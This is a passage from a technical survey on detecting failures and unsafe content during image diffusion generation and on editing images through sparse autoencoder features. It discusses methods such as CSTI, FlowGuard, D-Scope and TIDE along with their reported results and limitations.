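In video generation, Kwon, Lim and colleagues likewise score previews instead of internal units in *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026). Decoding a preview with CogVideoX-5B's own decoder takes about four seconds, roughly as long as a denoising step, so they trained a small converter that does it in 0.02 seconds. The system usually decides by step 11 of 50. If it predicts a failure, it first tries a correction that takes little compute, then rewrites the prompt and restarts. This added 16.6% to the average running time and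 gave slightly better quality than regenerating failed videos after they were finished, which added 43.7%. On a second model, Wan2.1-1.3B, regeneration gave better quality but took longer. The detector misses subtle motion errors.

### Predicting a failure and causing one

A scattered attention map could precede a missing bird for two reasons. The scatter may cause the failure, because the image positions don't use information from the word "bird" and so no bird forms. Or it may be a consequence of a picture that is already developing without anything like a bird, so that no position has a query that matches the word. The map predicts the failure equally well in both cases, but correcting the attention would help only in the first.

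A reliable predictor is enough for discarding a seed, just as it is for refusing an unsafe request. But a repair requires evidence from an intervention, which these probes don't provide.

Weak attention to a subject probably contributes to some failures. Attend-and-Excite adjusts the noisy image during generation to strengthen attention to the most neglected subject. In a comparison reported by Betti and colleagues, it raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with at least four of five objects from 11.7% to 28.0%, more than HEaD+ achieved with restarts. This evidence is not conclusive, because adjusting the noisy image changes more than the attention.

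The best place to detect a problem may also differ from the best place to correct it. In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, Wu and Summa (2026) used only the text encoder to build an index that distinguishes common combinations of objects and attributes from rare, riskier ones before denoising begins. In a test on six prompts, adjusting the text vectors made them represent the combinations better, while intervening on cross-attention raised the rate of correct colours by 2.7 percentage points.

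Restarting helps only if the outcome depends on the seed. If the generator always gets a prompt wrong, as it may with the square-wheeled bicycle, even a perfect detector would reject every attempt. HEaD+ handles such cases in the five-object test by stopping after the fifth restart and finishing the image from the seed with the most objects predicted to appear.

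## Can internal signals reveal unsafe content during generation?

An image can match its prompt and still show something the generator's operator forbids, most often nudity or violence. Operators usually look for such content by checking the prompt before generation, the finished image, or both.

A prompt check takes little compute, but it doesn't examine the image itself. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images from each prompt, changing only the seed. With I2P, a collection of risky prompts from real users, 83% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe image, but 32% of the images were unsafe. A filter that blocked every I2P prompt would therefore also block the 68% of images that were safe. Prompt checks are also unreliable on adversarial prompts, which hide an unsafe meaning in unusual wording. On three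 collections of these, the best prompt filter had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

An image check examines the finished picture, so it can run only after the generator has completed every step. It can also miss content that its classifier wasn't trained to recognize. For example, *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker as a filter for sexual content, so the checker offers no protection against gore.

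A monitor that reads the network during generation can take the seed into account and stop a run early. It may miss content that is small or forms late. Only the person running the generator can install the monitor, and someone with their own copy of an open model can remove it.

Some evidence suggests that internal signals could reveal unsafe content early in generation. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody bathroom scene at the first step only, then switched to a prompt for a dog on grass. The finished image still contained blood. This is a single example, but *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that harmful content passes from the text to the image in the first few steps and then spreads among the image positions. When a user supplies a picture to edit, unsafe content keeps entering from that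 picture during most of the steps, so an early check may be less reliable for editing.

### How CSTI scores a request

In October 2026, Li and colleagues introduced Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), which makes use of the prompted and unprompted runs that classifier-free guidance already performs at each step. At one chosen layer, CSTI subtracts the unprompted activations from the prompted ones:

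$$D_t=H_t^{\text{prompt}}-H_t^{\varnothing}.$$

Both runs start from the same noisy image, so the difference contains only what the prompt changes.

$D_t$ has a value for every channel at every image position. CSTI reduces each channel $j$ to its mean and its root mean square (RMS) over the $N$ positions:

$$\mu_{t,j}=\frac1N\sum_u D_{t,j,u},\qquad \rho_{t,j}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_u D_{t,j,u}^2}.$$

If the prompt raises a channel by 2 in one half of the image and lowers it by 2 in the other, the mean is 0, the same as if the prompt had no effect, but the RMS is 2. If the prompt raises the channel by 1 everywhere, the mean and RMS are both 1. If it lowers the channel by 1 everywhere, the mean is -1 but the RMS is still 1, so only the mean shows the direction. At a false-positive rate of 5%, CSTI caught 85.9% of unsafe requests with the means alone, 82.6% with the RMS values alone and 94.5% with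 both.

CSTI takes these measurements at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, which gives six numbers per channel. It puts them on a common scale and compresses them into 128 combinations, $v$, that capture most of the variation among the training examples. The risk score is then a weighted sum,

$$s=w\cdot v+b.$$

Li and colleagues fitted the weights with logistic regression on 144 plain examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, without using any adversarial prompts. Each combination of generator and concept needs its own detector.

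### Setting the threshold on safe prompts

To decide which scores are high enough to stop a run, Li and colleagues score another 200 safe prompts. For a new request with score $s$, they calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of safe prompts scoring at least }s}{200+1}$$

and stop the run if $p\le 0.075$. If 14 of the safe prompts score as high as the request, $p$ is 15/201, or 0.0746, and the run stops. If 15 do, $p$ is 16/201, or 0.0796, and it continues.

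The value of $p$ measures how unusual the score would be among safe requests, not the probability that a request is safe. If future safe requests are like the 200 in the calibration set, the rule will stop at most 7.5% of them on average.

In the tests, CSTI stopped 4.2% of harmless prompts under this rule. Versions that used only one of the three steps stopped between 10.4% and 15.9%, well above the limit, although the guarantee should hold for any score. The most likely explanation is that the harmless test prompts differed from the calibration prompts in ways that affected those versions more. An operator would therefore need to calibrate on its own users' requests and recalibrate when those requests change.

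Even a well-calibrated monitor makes many mistakes when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It stops 19 unsafe requests and 49 harmless ones, so 72% of the stops are mistakes. With traffic like this, passing flagged requests to a slower check would make more sense than refusing them.

### What CSTI catches and what it saves

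Li and colleagues tested CSTI on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, some of them adversarial. They compared it with three prompt filters and three methods that work during generation. IGD, from *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), uses the noise the network predicts. Wukong, by Liu and colleagues, uses features inside the U-Net, and DAG uses attention maps.

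The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that each method caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, with nudity and violence weighted equally. For this comparison, the researchers set the thresholds using the 300 harmless test prompts instead of the calibration rule.

| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Wukong | DAG | Best prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 84.2 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
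| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 54.0 | 40.3 |
| SDXL | 94.8 | 83.8 | 80.0 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 60.0 | 42.8 |
| Z-Image | 95.8 | 79.8 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 41.2 |

CSTI's lead is largest on the two transformers at the bottom of the table. IGD and Wukong were designed around U-Nets, and Li and colleagues had to adapt some methods to other architectures, so part of that lead may reflect how well the adaptations worked. CSTI was weaker on some prompts, catching 78% of one adversarial collection on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 83% to 86% of the violent I2P prompts on every generator except Z-Image.

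These percentages count unsafe requests, not unsafe images. Li and colleagues treat every prompt in an unsafe collection as unsafe, whatever image results. But many adversarial prompts no longer work on current models. *InGuard* reports that one such collection produced pornographic images only 11% of the time on Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image. CSTI flagged 93% of that collection on Z-Image, so most of the runs it stopped would probably have produced acceptable images. Li and colleagues flag these prompts deliberately, because even a failed attack may lower image quality. Still, the results show that CSTI can detect unsafe requests, but not how well it predicts whether a particular seed will produce an unsafe image.

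Stopping after step 15 cut the running time by 61% to 72%, from 6.6 seconds to 1.9 on SDXL and from 62 seconds to 23 on Z-Image. Only stopped requests save time, so the average saving is below 5% in the example above, where the detector stops 68 of every 1,000 requests. Deciding earlier would save more time but miss more unsafe requests. With step 5 alone, the detector caught 88% of nudity requests and 85% of violence requests. CSTI needs a generator that uses classifier-free guidance, because without it there is no prompt-free run to subtract. On models that take only four steps, the researchers would have to choose new checkpoints.

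A separate test used OVERT-mini, a set of harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. Li and colleagues adapted the trainable methods on 200 of these prompts and tested every method on 1,600 others. The table shows the percentage that each method wrongly flagged.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| DAG | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| IGD | 15.8 | 16.2 |
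| Latent Guard (prompt filter) | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| Wukong | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| GuardT2I (prompt filter) | 32.5 | 26.1 |
| Text classifier (prompt filter) | 38.4 | 38.4 |

CSTI and DAG did best, but the test measures only false alarms, so a detector that became less sensitive during the adaptation would also do well. DAG's low false-alarm rate is less impressive given how many unsafe requests it misses.

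### Predicted noise and U-Net features

IGD is even simpler than CSTI. It takes the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50 and feeds it to a small five-layer classifier. This noise is the generator's output for that step, so IGD doesn't depend on finding a particular layer or unit. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs. It classified 91% of prompts correctly in a test with plainly unsafe prompts and 94% in one with adversarial prompts. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would give 50%.

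When IGD is set to catch 95% of the plainly unsafe prompts, it also flags 26% of harmless ones. Its accuracy falls from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then returns to 90% at step 50. A classifier that only recognised the emerging picture should improve as the picture became clearer, so the early signal may reflect the prompt's general influence. It may even reflect style, because I2P prompts and photo captions differ in much more than safety, and the training and test sets both use these two sources.

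Wukong avoids part of this problem by training on labels for the actual images, so the same prompt could count as safe with one seed and unsafe with another. A vision-language model labelled 76,400 pictures, and the researchers checked about a tenth of them by hand.

At step 10, Wukong turns seven words for unsafe categories, such as "violence", into vectors and reuses the U-Net's cross-attention weights to find where the developing image matches each word. Additional trained layers convert the matches into seven probabilities. The AUC was 0.95 on the researchers' own test set, 0.88 on I2P, and 0.83 to 0.92 on the adversarial collections that defeated the prompt filters. Even a reading at the first step gave an AUC above 0.7.

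### Rough previews of the picture

Another approach is to turn the half-finished latent into a rough picture and run an ordinary image classifier on it. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) fit a simple linear decoder for each generator, using as few as 100 pairs of latents and images. The decoder produces a blurry 128 × 128 pixel picture, a filter removes fine-grained noise, and a single classifier shared by all the generators classifies the result. Because every generator's latents become ordinary pictures, the classifier can work on generators it was not trained on.

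At generation step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 score was 0.86 to 0.90 on the five generators it was trained on and 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. F1 combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. FlowGuard's performance on the other generators is useful but uneven, since it missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

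FlowGuard's reported advantage over existing detectors, more than 30% in F1, also needs careful interpretation. Those detectors were not trained on noisy previews, and one of them flagged every image. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.731, almost the same as FlowGuard's 0.739. Accuracy shows the difference better, at 58% for flagging every image and 80% for FlowGuard.

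*InGuard* includes a detector that reads the one-step estimate of the finished image without decoding it from latent form. The researchers first trained a network to extract from latents the features that an image-recognition network extracts from photographs, then trained it on labelled generations. On five recent generators, the detector's average F1 was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a classifier applied to the finished images. The detector reads the estimate after 44% to 50% of the steps, so stopping a run at that point skips at least half the steps.

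This is good evidence that waiting for the final picture adds little accuracy, at least for the three types of content tested: pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters. The method needs a separate network of about 89 million parameters for each generator, far more than CSTI's weighted sum uses.

The detector is part of a larger system that also screens prompts and adjusts the text vectors of risky ones. The full system made 97.9% to 98.8% of requests safe, about the same as a conventional combination of prompt and image filters. It blocked or visibly altered 2.6% to 4.5% of the images that would have been safe anyway, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional filters. That improvement may come mainly from adjusting risky prompts instead of refusing them, and the comparison doesn't show how much the detector contributed.

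### Correcting attention instead of stopping

A monitor can also trigger a correction. *GuardPaint* (2026) checks intermediate images and redraws only the unsafe regions. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) adjusts attention inside the network. It fits a sparse logistic regression to labelled examples to get a pattern of weights associated with unsafe images for each attention head. At every step, the method scores the current attention against these patterns, shifts it to lower the score while keeping it close to a safe reference, and runs the network again with the adjusted attention.

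The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using FLUX.1-dev with an add-on that others had trained to produce explicit images. The table shows the percentage of images flagged by a nudity detector and by a vision-language model.

| Prompts and judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, nudity detector | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| I2P, vision-language model | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial prompts, nudity detector | 81.5 | 70.5 |
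| Adversarial prompts, vision-language model | 60.0 | 48.0 |

The method beat the five alternatives, but according to the nudity detector, most of the nudity remained. The judges also disagree so much on I2P that it is hard to say how serious the remaining problem is. Azam and colleagues measure the effect of the whole correction, so their results can't be compared directly with the detection rates of CSTI or IGD. A weak result could mean that the score missed unsafe attention, or that the score detected it but the adjustment was too small.

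### One feature or many channels?

Most of these monitors combine thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning. In an appendix to *D-Scope*, Xu and colleagues tested whether a single SAE feature could detect nudity. They used SANA-Sprint, a diffusion transformer that they ran for one step, and a dictionary of 18,432 features.

The researchers wrote nude and non-nude versions of prompts for 40 scenes. They used 20 scenes to choose a feature and kept the other 20 for testing. People labelled each image by what it actually showed. For each feature, the researchers averaged the 16 strongest responses among the 1,024 image positions. They chose feature 4867 because its average best separated nude from non-nude images among the 77 labelled images from the first 20 scenes.

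The test set contained 35 nude and 83 non-nude images. Forty of the non-nude images came from prompts chosen to cause confusion, with content such as swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs. Feature 4867 had an AUC of 0.980. The result hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of positions they averaged from 4 to all 1,024, and each version of the search chose the same feature.

So one nameable feature can be enough to detect one fairly specific concept in one generator. CSTI's average AUC is also 0.980, but on a much harder test covering five generators, two concepts and many adversarial prompts. Xu and colleagues set no threshold, so they give no false-positive rate for their feature. With 83 non-nude images, an estimated rate near 5% would be based on about four false positives. The feature is also read during the generator's only step, so there are no later steps to skip.

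Violence is probably harder to capture with one feature, because it includes things as different as blood, weapons and fighting. Wukong offers indirect evidence that a name alone is a weak basis for detection. When Liu and colleagues removed the main processing layers that follow the word matching, the AUC on their own test set fell from 0.95 to 0.78, so much of the accuracy came from layers whose contents have no names.

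CSTI is similar to a single feature when it uses only the channel means. Its score is then a weighted sum of average activations, so at each checkpoint it measures activity along one direction in the layer, much as an SAE encoder does before its threshold. This version caught 85.9% of unsafe requests. Adding the RMS values raised this to 94.5%, so a useful part of the signal lies in how strongly channels respond to the prompt, regardless of sign, which a single direction of this kind can't capture. Nobody has yet compared CSTI with the best single feature on the same images to measure how much accuracy using more channels adds.

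A spread-out signal is harder to explain than a single feature. Suppose both kinds of monitor wrongly block a picture of a swimmer. With feature 4867, a reviewer can see which part of the picture activated it, look at other images that do the same, and may find that it responds to wet skin. CSTI averages over all positions and then mixes the channels, so its score doesn't show where the signal came from or what triggered it. The reviewer can only collect more false alarms and look for a pattern. For the same reason, a shortcut such as IGD's possible reliance on style could go unnoticed.

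On the other hand, a monitor that relies on one feature may be easier to evade, since an attacker would only need to keep one number low. The adversarial prompts in these studies were mostly written to get past prompt filters and older safeguards, not these monitors. Azam and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who worked out what their method detects might be able to evade it.

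## How precisely can a single unit adjust an image?

Feature 4867 shows that one feature can be enough to recognise a concept. Using one feature to adjust a picture is harder, because the change has to appear in the right place and leave everything else as it was. For example, making a dress red shouldn't alter the wearer's face or the street around her.

### From StyleGAN channels to painted features

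StyleGAN is a GAN that rescales each of its channels separately, using values that it computes from the random input. Researchers were already editing its images by changing the vectors from which it computes these values. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) treats each value as a control and looks for the ones that change the appearance of a single region. Ideally, each control would change one attribute and each attribute would have one control. The single-channel controls came closer to this than the vectors did, and using them to change one attribute changed the others less.

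A StyleGAN channel value applies to the whole picture, so the edit is local only if the channel mainly affects one region. With SAE features, the user can choose the region as well. In Surkov and colleagues' app SAEPaint, the user picks a feature of SDXL Turbo, paints over part of the picture and sets a strength. The app adds the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by that strength, at the painted positions while the model generates the image.

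SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt, and Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries for the four that most influence the image. After experimenting with the app, they concluded that one block sets the overall composition, another adds local detail, and a third adds colour, texture and style. They could not determine the role of the fourth.

### What RIEBench measures

Surkov and colleagues created the benchmark RIEBench to quantify these impressions. It uses pairs of generated images, like the pig and the bunny described earlier. The model then generates the bunny again, subtracting some of the bunny's features inside its outline and adding some of the pig's.

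RIEBench covers nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing its content, pose, colour or material, or the picture's background or style. For each kind, the researchers inspected 50 pairs by hand. They kept the 296 of 450 pairs in which both images showed what they should and the outlines fitted. The benchmark therefore leaves out prompts that the generator gets wrong from the start.

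An edit scores well if the new image matches the other prompt closely (high CLIP similarity) and differs little from the original image (low LPIPS). For a given amount of change, SAE features gave a better match than neurons in every category except deletion, where the object often moved to another part of the picture. In the same eight categories, SAE features also beat dense steering, which transfers the whole difference in activations without splitting it into features.

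RIEBench doesn't show what a single feature can do, because it transfers many at once (160 in one setting). As the number grows, the result approaches that of dense steering, since the features together rebuild almost the whole activation. Unlike dense steering, features let a user transfer only part of the activation.

The benchmark also recorded which blocks supplied the features. The style block supplied the most for changes of colour, material, background and style, and the detail block for the other five categories. The composition block supplied very few, which surprised the researchers because its features had strong effects in the app. This may be because the two images in a pair are generated from the same noise and from prompts that share most of their wording, so their compositions are already similar and there are few composition features to transfer.

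Shabalin and colleagues steered the larger FLUX.1 by adding single features to chosen areas of the picture. The result usually resembled the images that activate the feature most strongly, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime feature affected a cartoon but not a person. Subtracting a feature was less effective. It sometimes worked, but could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts. They show examples of these edits but don't measure how often each kind succeeds.

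Surkov and colleagues similarly found that the detail block works well for local edits as long as the surroundings suit the feature. The door channels in GANs had the same limitation, because they produced doors on buildings but not in the sky.

### Finding a feature with a text query

To choose features, RIEBench needs a picture that already contains the wanted change. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues introduced D-Scope, which needs only a short description such as "red dress".

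D-Scope first builds an index of what each feature responds to. The generator produces 10,000 images, and for each feature the method finds the position in every image where the feature is most active. It cuts out a small patch around that position and keeps the 64 patches with the highest activity. A feature that is active in fewer than 64 images doesn't enter the index. SigLIP 2 turns each patch $P_{ij}$ into a vector $E(P_{ij})$. The index entry for feature $i$ is an average of these vectors, weighted by the feature's activity $a_{ij}$ and rescaled to length 1:

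$$v_i\propto\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij}).$$

SigLIP 2 also turns the query into a vector, and D-Scope picks the feature whose entry is closest to that vector in direction. Nobody has to name the features beforehand, and the user can check the 64 patches to see if the choice makes sense.

A direct search for "red dress" tends to fail because most of the phrase's meaning is about dresses, so the best match may be a feature for dresses of any colour, which doesn't help turn a dress red. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and searches with the result.

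Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first for how dress-like something is and the second for how red it is. Let "dress" be (1, 0) and "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), which is mostly red. The table shows how two features would score, where a higher score is a better match.

| Feature | Index entry | Score for "red dress" | Score for "red dress" minus "dress" |
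|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses of any colour | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| Red things | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The direct search picks the dress feature, and the contrastive search picks the red one. If the original prompt already specifies a competing state, D-Scope subtracts that state instead. For example, to make a rosebud open, it subtracts "rose bud" from "rose in full bloom".

### Pushing inside a mask

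Once D-Scope has a feature, it generates the picture again from the same prompt and noise. A segmentation model has already outlined the dress in the original picture, and at every denoising step the method adds the feature's direction inside that outline:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u.$$

As before, $M_p$ is the mask, $\rho$ is the steering strength and $\hat u$ is the feature's direction. Xu and colleagues measure $R(t)$, the typical activation length at step $t$, on 200 unmodified images.

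For example, suppose a layer has two channels, a typical activation length of 50, a strength of 0.2 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). The push has length 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the method adds (6, 8). A position on the dress with activation (10, 45) becomes (16, 53), while a position on the wall with the same activation stays at (10, 45). If the typical length rises to 80 at another step, the same strength adds (9.6, 12.8), so the push grows in proportion to the typical length.

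The mask controls where the method adds the direction, but the effect can spread outside it. In later layers, attention lets positions on the wall use information from positions on the dress, and in a model with several steps, the altered picture is the input to the next step. The wall can therefore change even though the method doesn't edit its activations directly.

### A test on 1,000 edits

Xu and colleagues tested D-Scope on 100 target concepts, each in ten contexts. The concepts are divided equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair) and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). The prompt leaves the attribute unspecified in half the contexts and specifies a different one in the other half, such as a green dress when the target is a red one.

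They measured success as the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target description and a crop around the object. They measured off-target change by computing LPIPS outside the object's outline. They ran the test on SANA-Sprint, on Nitro-1-PixArt (another one-step diffusion transformer), and on SANA, the slower model SANA-Sprint is derived from.

Two reference methods provide a comparison for single-feature edits. The first generates the picture from the same noise, with a new prompt that describes the wanted result. The second also generates that picture, but uses it only to find a dense direction, which is the average activation on the object in the new picture minus the average in the original. It then adds this direction to the original run inside the same mask. Both methods use information that D-Scope doesn't have.

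The table shows the results, multiplied by 1,000. For the single feature, it gives the dictionary with the largest gain, using the contrastive search.

| Generator | Method | Gain on the object | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | New prompt | 37.9 | 393 |
| SANA-Sprint | Dense direction | 38.8 | 147 |
| SANA-Sprint | Single feature | 33.4 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | New prompt | 36.4 | 290 |
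| Nitro-1-PixArt | Dense direction | 29.0 | 60 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Single feature | 22.6 | 54 |
| SANA | New prompt | 39.3 | 421 |
| SANA | Dense direction | 34.8 | 219 |
| SANA | Single feature | 30.0 | 242 |

The single feature reached 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% on SANA. These are the best of 15 dictionaries for each generator. The averages over all 15 were 79%, 69% and 82%. (A wider study of 150 dictionaries, which also covers other layers, bears on how reliably such features can be found.)

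The scores overstate the method's performance because the researchers tried ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5, for each case and kept whichever gave the largest gain. To get the same results, a user would have to generate and score ten versions of every picture. The researchers chose the dense direction's strength the same way, so the percentages are less inflated than the gains themselves.

SigLIP 2 is also used to select the feature, choose the strength and score the result, so a feature could score well for "wooden" without making the image look wooden to a person. The benchmark doesn't include random directions either, which would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best of ten attempts. And a gain in similarity doesn't measure how many of the dresses turned red.

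Changing the prompt gave a larger gain than the best single feature on all three generators, though on SANA-Sprint it fell slightly short of the dense direction. Its real gain may be larger, because the crop stays where the object was in the original picture, so an object that moves can lose points. Changing the prompt also altered the rest of the picture more than the single feature did, by a factor of 2.4 on SANA-Sprint, 5.3 on Nitro-1-PixArt and 1.7 on SANA.

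A new prompt is the better tool for someone who wants a red dress and doesn't mind a new background. A single feature is useful when the rest of the picture has to stay recognisable. However, the new prompt was used without a mask, so the comparison doesn't show that a feature is better than other ways of confining an edit to one region.

Colour and texture were easier to change than state or geometry, such as opening an umbrella. This may be because a push in one direction at every position on the object suits an edit like making a surface redder, while opening an umbrella requires different changes at different positions.

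### A stronger effect is not always a more local one

The contrastive search produced larger average gains than the direct search with every dictionary on every generator. The average gain rose by about 40% on SANA-Sprint (21.8 to 30.6) and 44% on SANA (19.8 to 28.4), but by only 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt (17.9 to 19.9). The stronger edits were not always more precise. The change outside the object fell with 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, but with only eight on SANA-Sprint, and it rose with all 15 on SANA.

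A plausible explanation from Xu and colleagues is that D-Scope selects a feature by what activates it, but the spread of the effect depends on what the feature's decoder direction adds to the layer. A feature that responds only to red cloth may add something that later layers use to change the lighting of the whole room.

Increasing the strength can also change the rest of the image more without improving the edit. With one of the features for a red dress, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 gave no further gain on the dress but nearly doubled the change elsewhere. A careful user would choose the lowest strength that makes the edit visible. The benchmark instead chooses the strength with the largest gain and considers change elsewhere only to break ties, so its figures for that change may be higher than a careful user would get.

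Mazur and colleagues found two features that respond to the same thing but differ in precision. One, in layer 12 of FLUX.1-schnell, is active on reflections in water, mirrors and other shiny surfaces, but not on the objects being reflected. In its attribution graph, by far the largest source is a layer 11 feature that is active in much the same places.

They suppressed each feature in turn by multiplying its activity by −30, using 17 prompts with five seeds each. Suppressing the layer-11 feature removed or noticeably weakened the reflection in 44 of the 85 images, and suppressing the layer-12 feature did so in 48. The water or mirror itself stayed intact in 38 of those 44 images (86%) with the layer-11 feature, but in only 18 of the 48 (38%) with the layer-12 feature. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, which have far less influence on the layer-12 feature, changed nothing in any of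 the 85 images.

The two features' activation maps gave no reason to prefer the earlier one. The graph suggested it, but only the intervention showed that it was more precise. One pair of features doesn't establish that earlier features are generally more local. Both features in this pair also failed to weaken the reflection in nearly half of the images.

### How hard and when to push

Changing how strongly a feature is amplified can change what a picture shows, as well as how prominent the feature's concept is. Given the prompt "a bat", FLUX draws the animal. Mazur and colleagues amplified a group of five text features for baseball-related words such as "batter" and "glove". At a moderate strength, a baseball bat appeared next to the animal. At a higher strength, with most seeds, a baseball player replaced the animal. Across ten prompts with three seeds each, 33% of images showed the baseball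 meaning when they multiplied the features' activity by 30, and 70% did when they multiplied it by 100. A strength slider for such features would therefore not change one picture smoothly into another.

Timing can matter even more. In FLUX.1-schnell, which takes four steps, the text stream supplies most of the attribution at the first step and very little at the last. If the graphs are right, changing a text feature late should have little effect. Mazur and colleagues tested this by suppressing a group of text features for "cat" during only two of the four steps, using 12 prompts for cat pictures with three seeds each. Suppressing the features at the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while doing so at the last two steps removed it from none.

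Similarly, on one prompt for a watercolour painting, suppressing the watercolour features early removed the style, while suppressing them late left the picture visually unchanged. By the third step, the image stream evidently contains both the cat and the style and no longer needs the text to maintain them. This result applies to features in the text stream, and features in the image stream might still change details late in the process.

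Steering at more steps than necessary can also cause unwanted changes. Shabalin and colleagues added their FLUX features during only the first five of seven steps, because steering at all seven caused noticeable artifacts. D-Scope steers at every step, which makes no difference in a one-step model but may account for some of the off-target change on SANA. With the same dictionary and search, the change outside the object was 157 on SANA-Sprint and 235 on SANA, while the gain was slightly lower on SANA (28.8, compared with 31.7 on SANA-Sprint). The two generators differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra steps.

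### Telling the dictionary which step it is

Most dictionaries don't take the denoising step into account, although activations early in the process, when the image is mostly noise, look very different from those at the end. TIDE, a method that Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, gives the SAE this information. Before encoding an activation $x$, it rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the step $t$:

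$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t).$$

A small network learns the two amounts. This adjustment compensates for some of the difference between steps, so one dictionary can serve all of them.

Huang and colleagues trained a TIDE dictionary for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α. On images outside the training set, the step information reduced the mean squared error of the copied activations by about a fifth, from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but raised their cosine similarity to the originals only from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions raised the similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962, without any step information.

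Copying errors matter here because TIDE replaces the layer's activations with its own copy, so it can damage the picture before anyone changes a feature. SAEPaint and D-Scope avoid this by leaving the original activations in place and adding a direction to them. With TIDE's default settings, FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45, compared with 7.93 for a plain SAE. The damage depended heavily on the location:

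| Where TIDE replaces the activations | FID | Score for matching colours to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.30 | 0.688 |
| Block 4 | 10.49 | 0.495 |
| Block 10 | 8.92 | 0.607 |
| Block 27 | 7.64 | 0.672 |
| Block 28 | 7.34 | 0.672 |

Early replacement does the most damage, probably because an error in block 4 passes through 24 more blocks before it reaches the picture. Huang and colleagues recommend block 27, the second to last. At that block, however, a plain SAE had a lower FID than TIDE (7.34 vs. 7.64) and a better score on complex prompts (0.382 vs. 0.352), so adding the step information didn't improve every measure.

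To edit images, Huang and colleagues changed the most active features in block 27. They removed rococo ornament from a building, made a boy look older, and altered a building's shape and orientation. Each edit is a single example and changes many features at once. In a preprint of the same work, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the edits don't match those of highly optimised methods, including GANs, when quality is critical, and that complex scenes remain difficult. They suggest that limiting the number of active features may leave too little information for a good edit.

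In the 2026 paper's one measured application, editing with TIDE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the success rate of unsafe I2P prompts from 17.8% to 0.64%, but FID rose from 16.40 to 19.72. Another SAE method, which steers the text encoder, did slightly better on both measures, at 0.42% and 18.59.

### Recording when a feature enters the picture

TIDE still treats each step separately, so it doesn't directly show when something new enters the picture. Yeung and colleagues designed the residualized temporal SAE (ReSAE) to do this. It looks at the whole trajectory of a position's activations, sampled at six points during the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A linear formula predicts each activation from the one before, and the SAE receives the first activation and then only the prediction errors:

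$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i).$$

Suppose the activity for "grass" at the six points is 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, and the formula predicts that each value will stay the same. After the initial activity of 0, the prediction errors are 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. An SAE trained on the original activations has to reproduce the 4 four times, while ReSAE records it only once, when the grass appears. Running the same formula forwards can then recover the full trajectory, which gives each feature a different direction to add at each step.

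Most ReSAE features are tied to a particular time, as intended. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the new activity falls in one of the five intervals between sampled points, compared with 4% of features in an SAE trained on the original trajectories. The drawback is that ReSAE reproduces the activations themselves less accurately, accounting for 47% of their variance compared with 58% for the other SAE. However, it accounted for more of the variance in the changes between points, at 31% compared with 18%.

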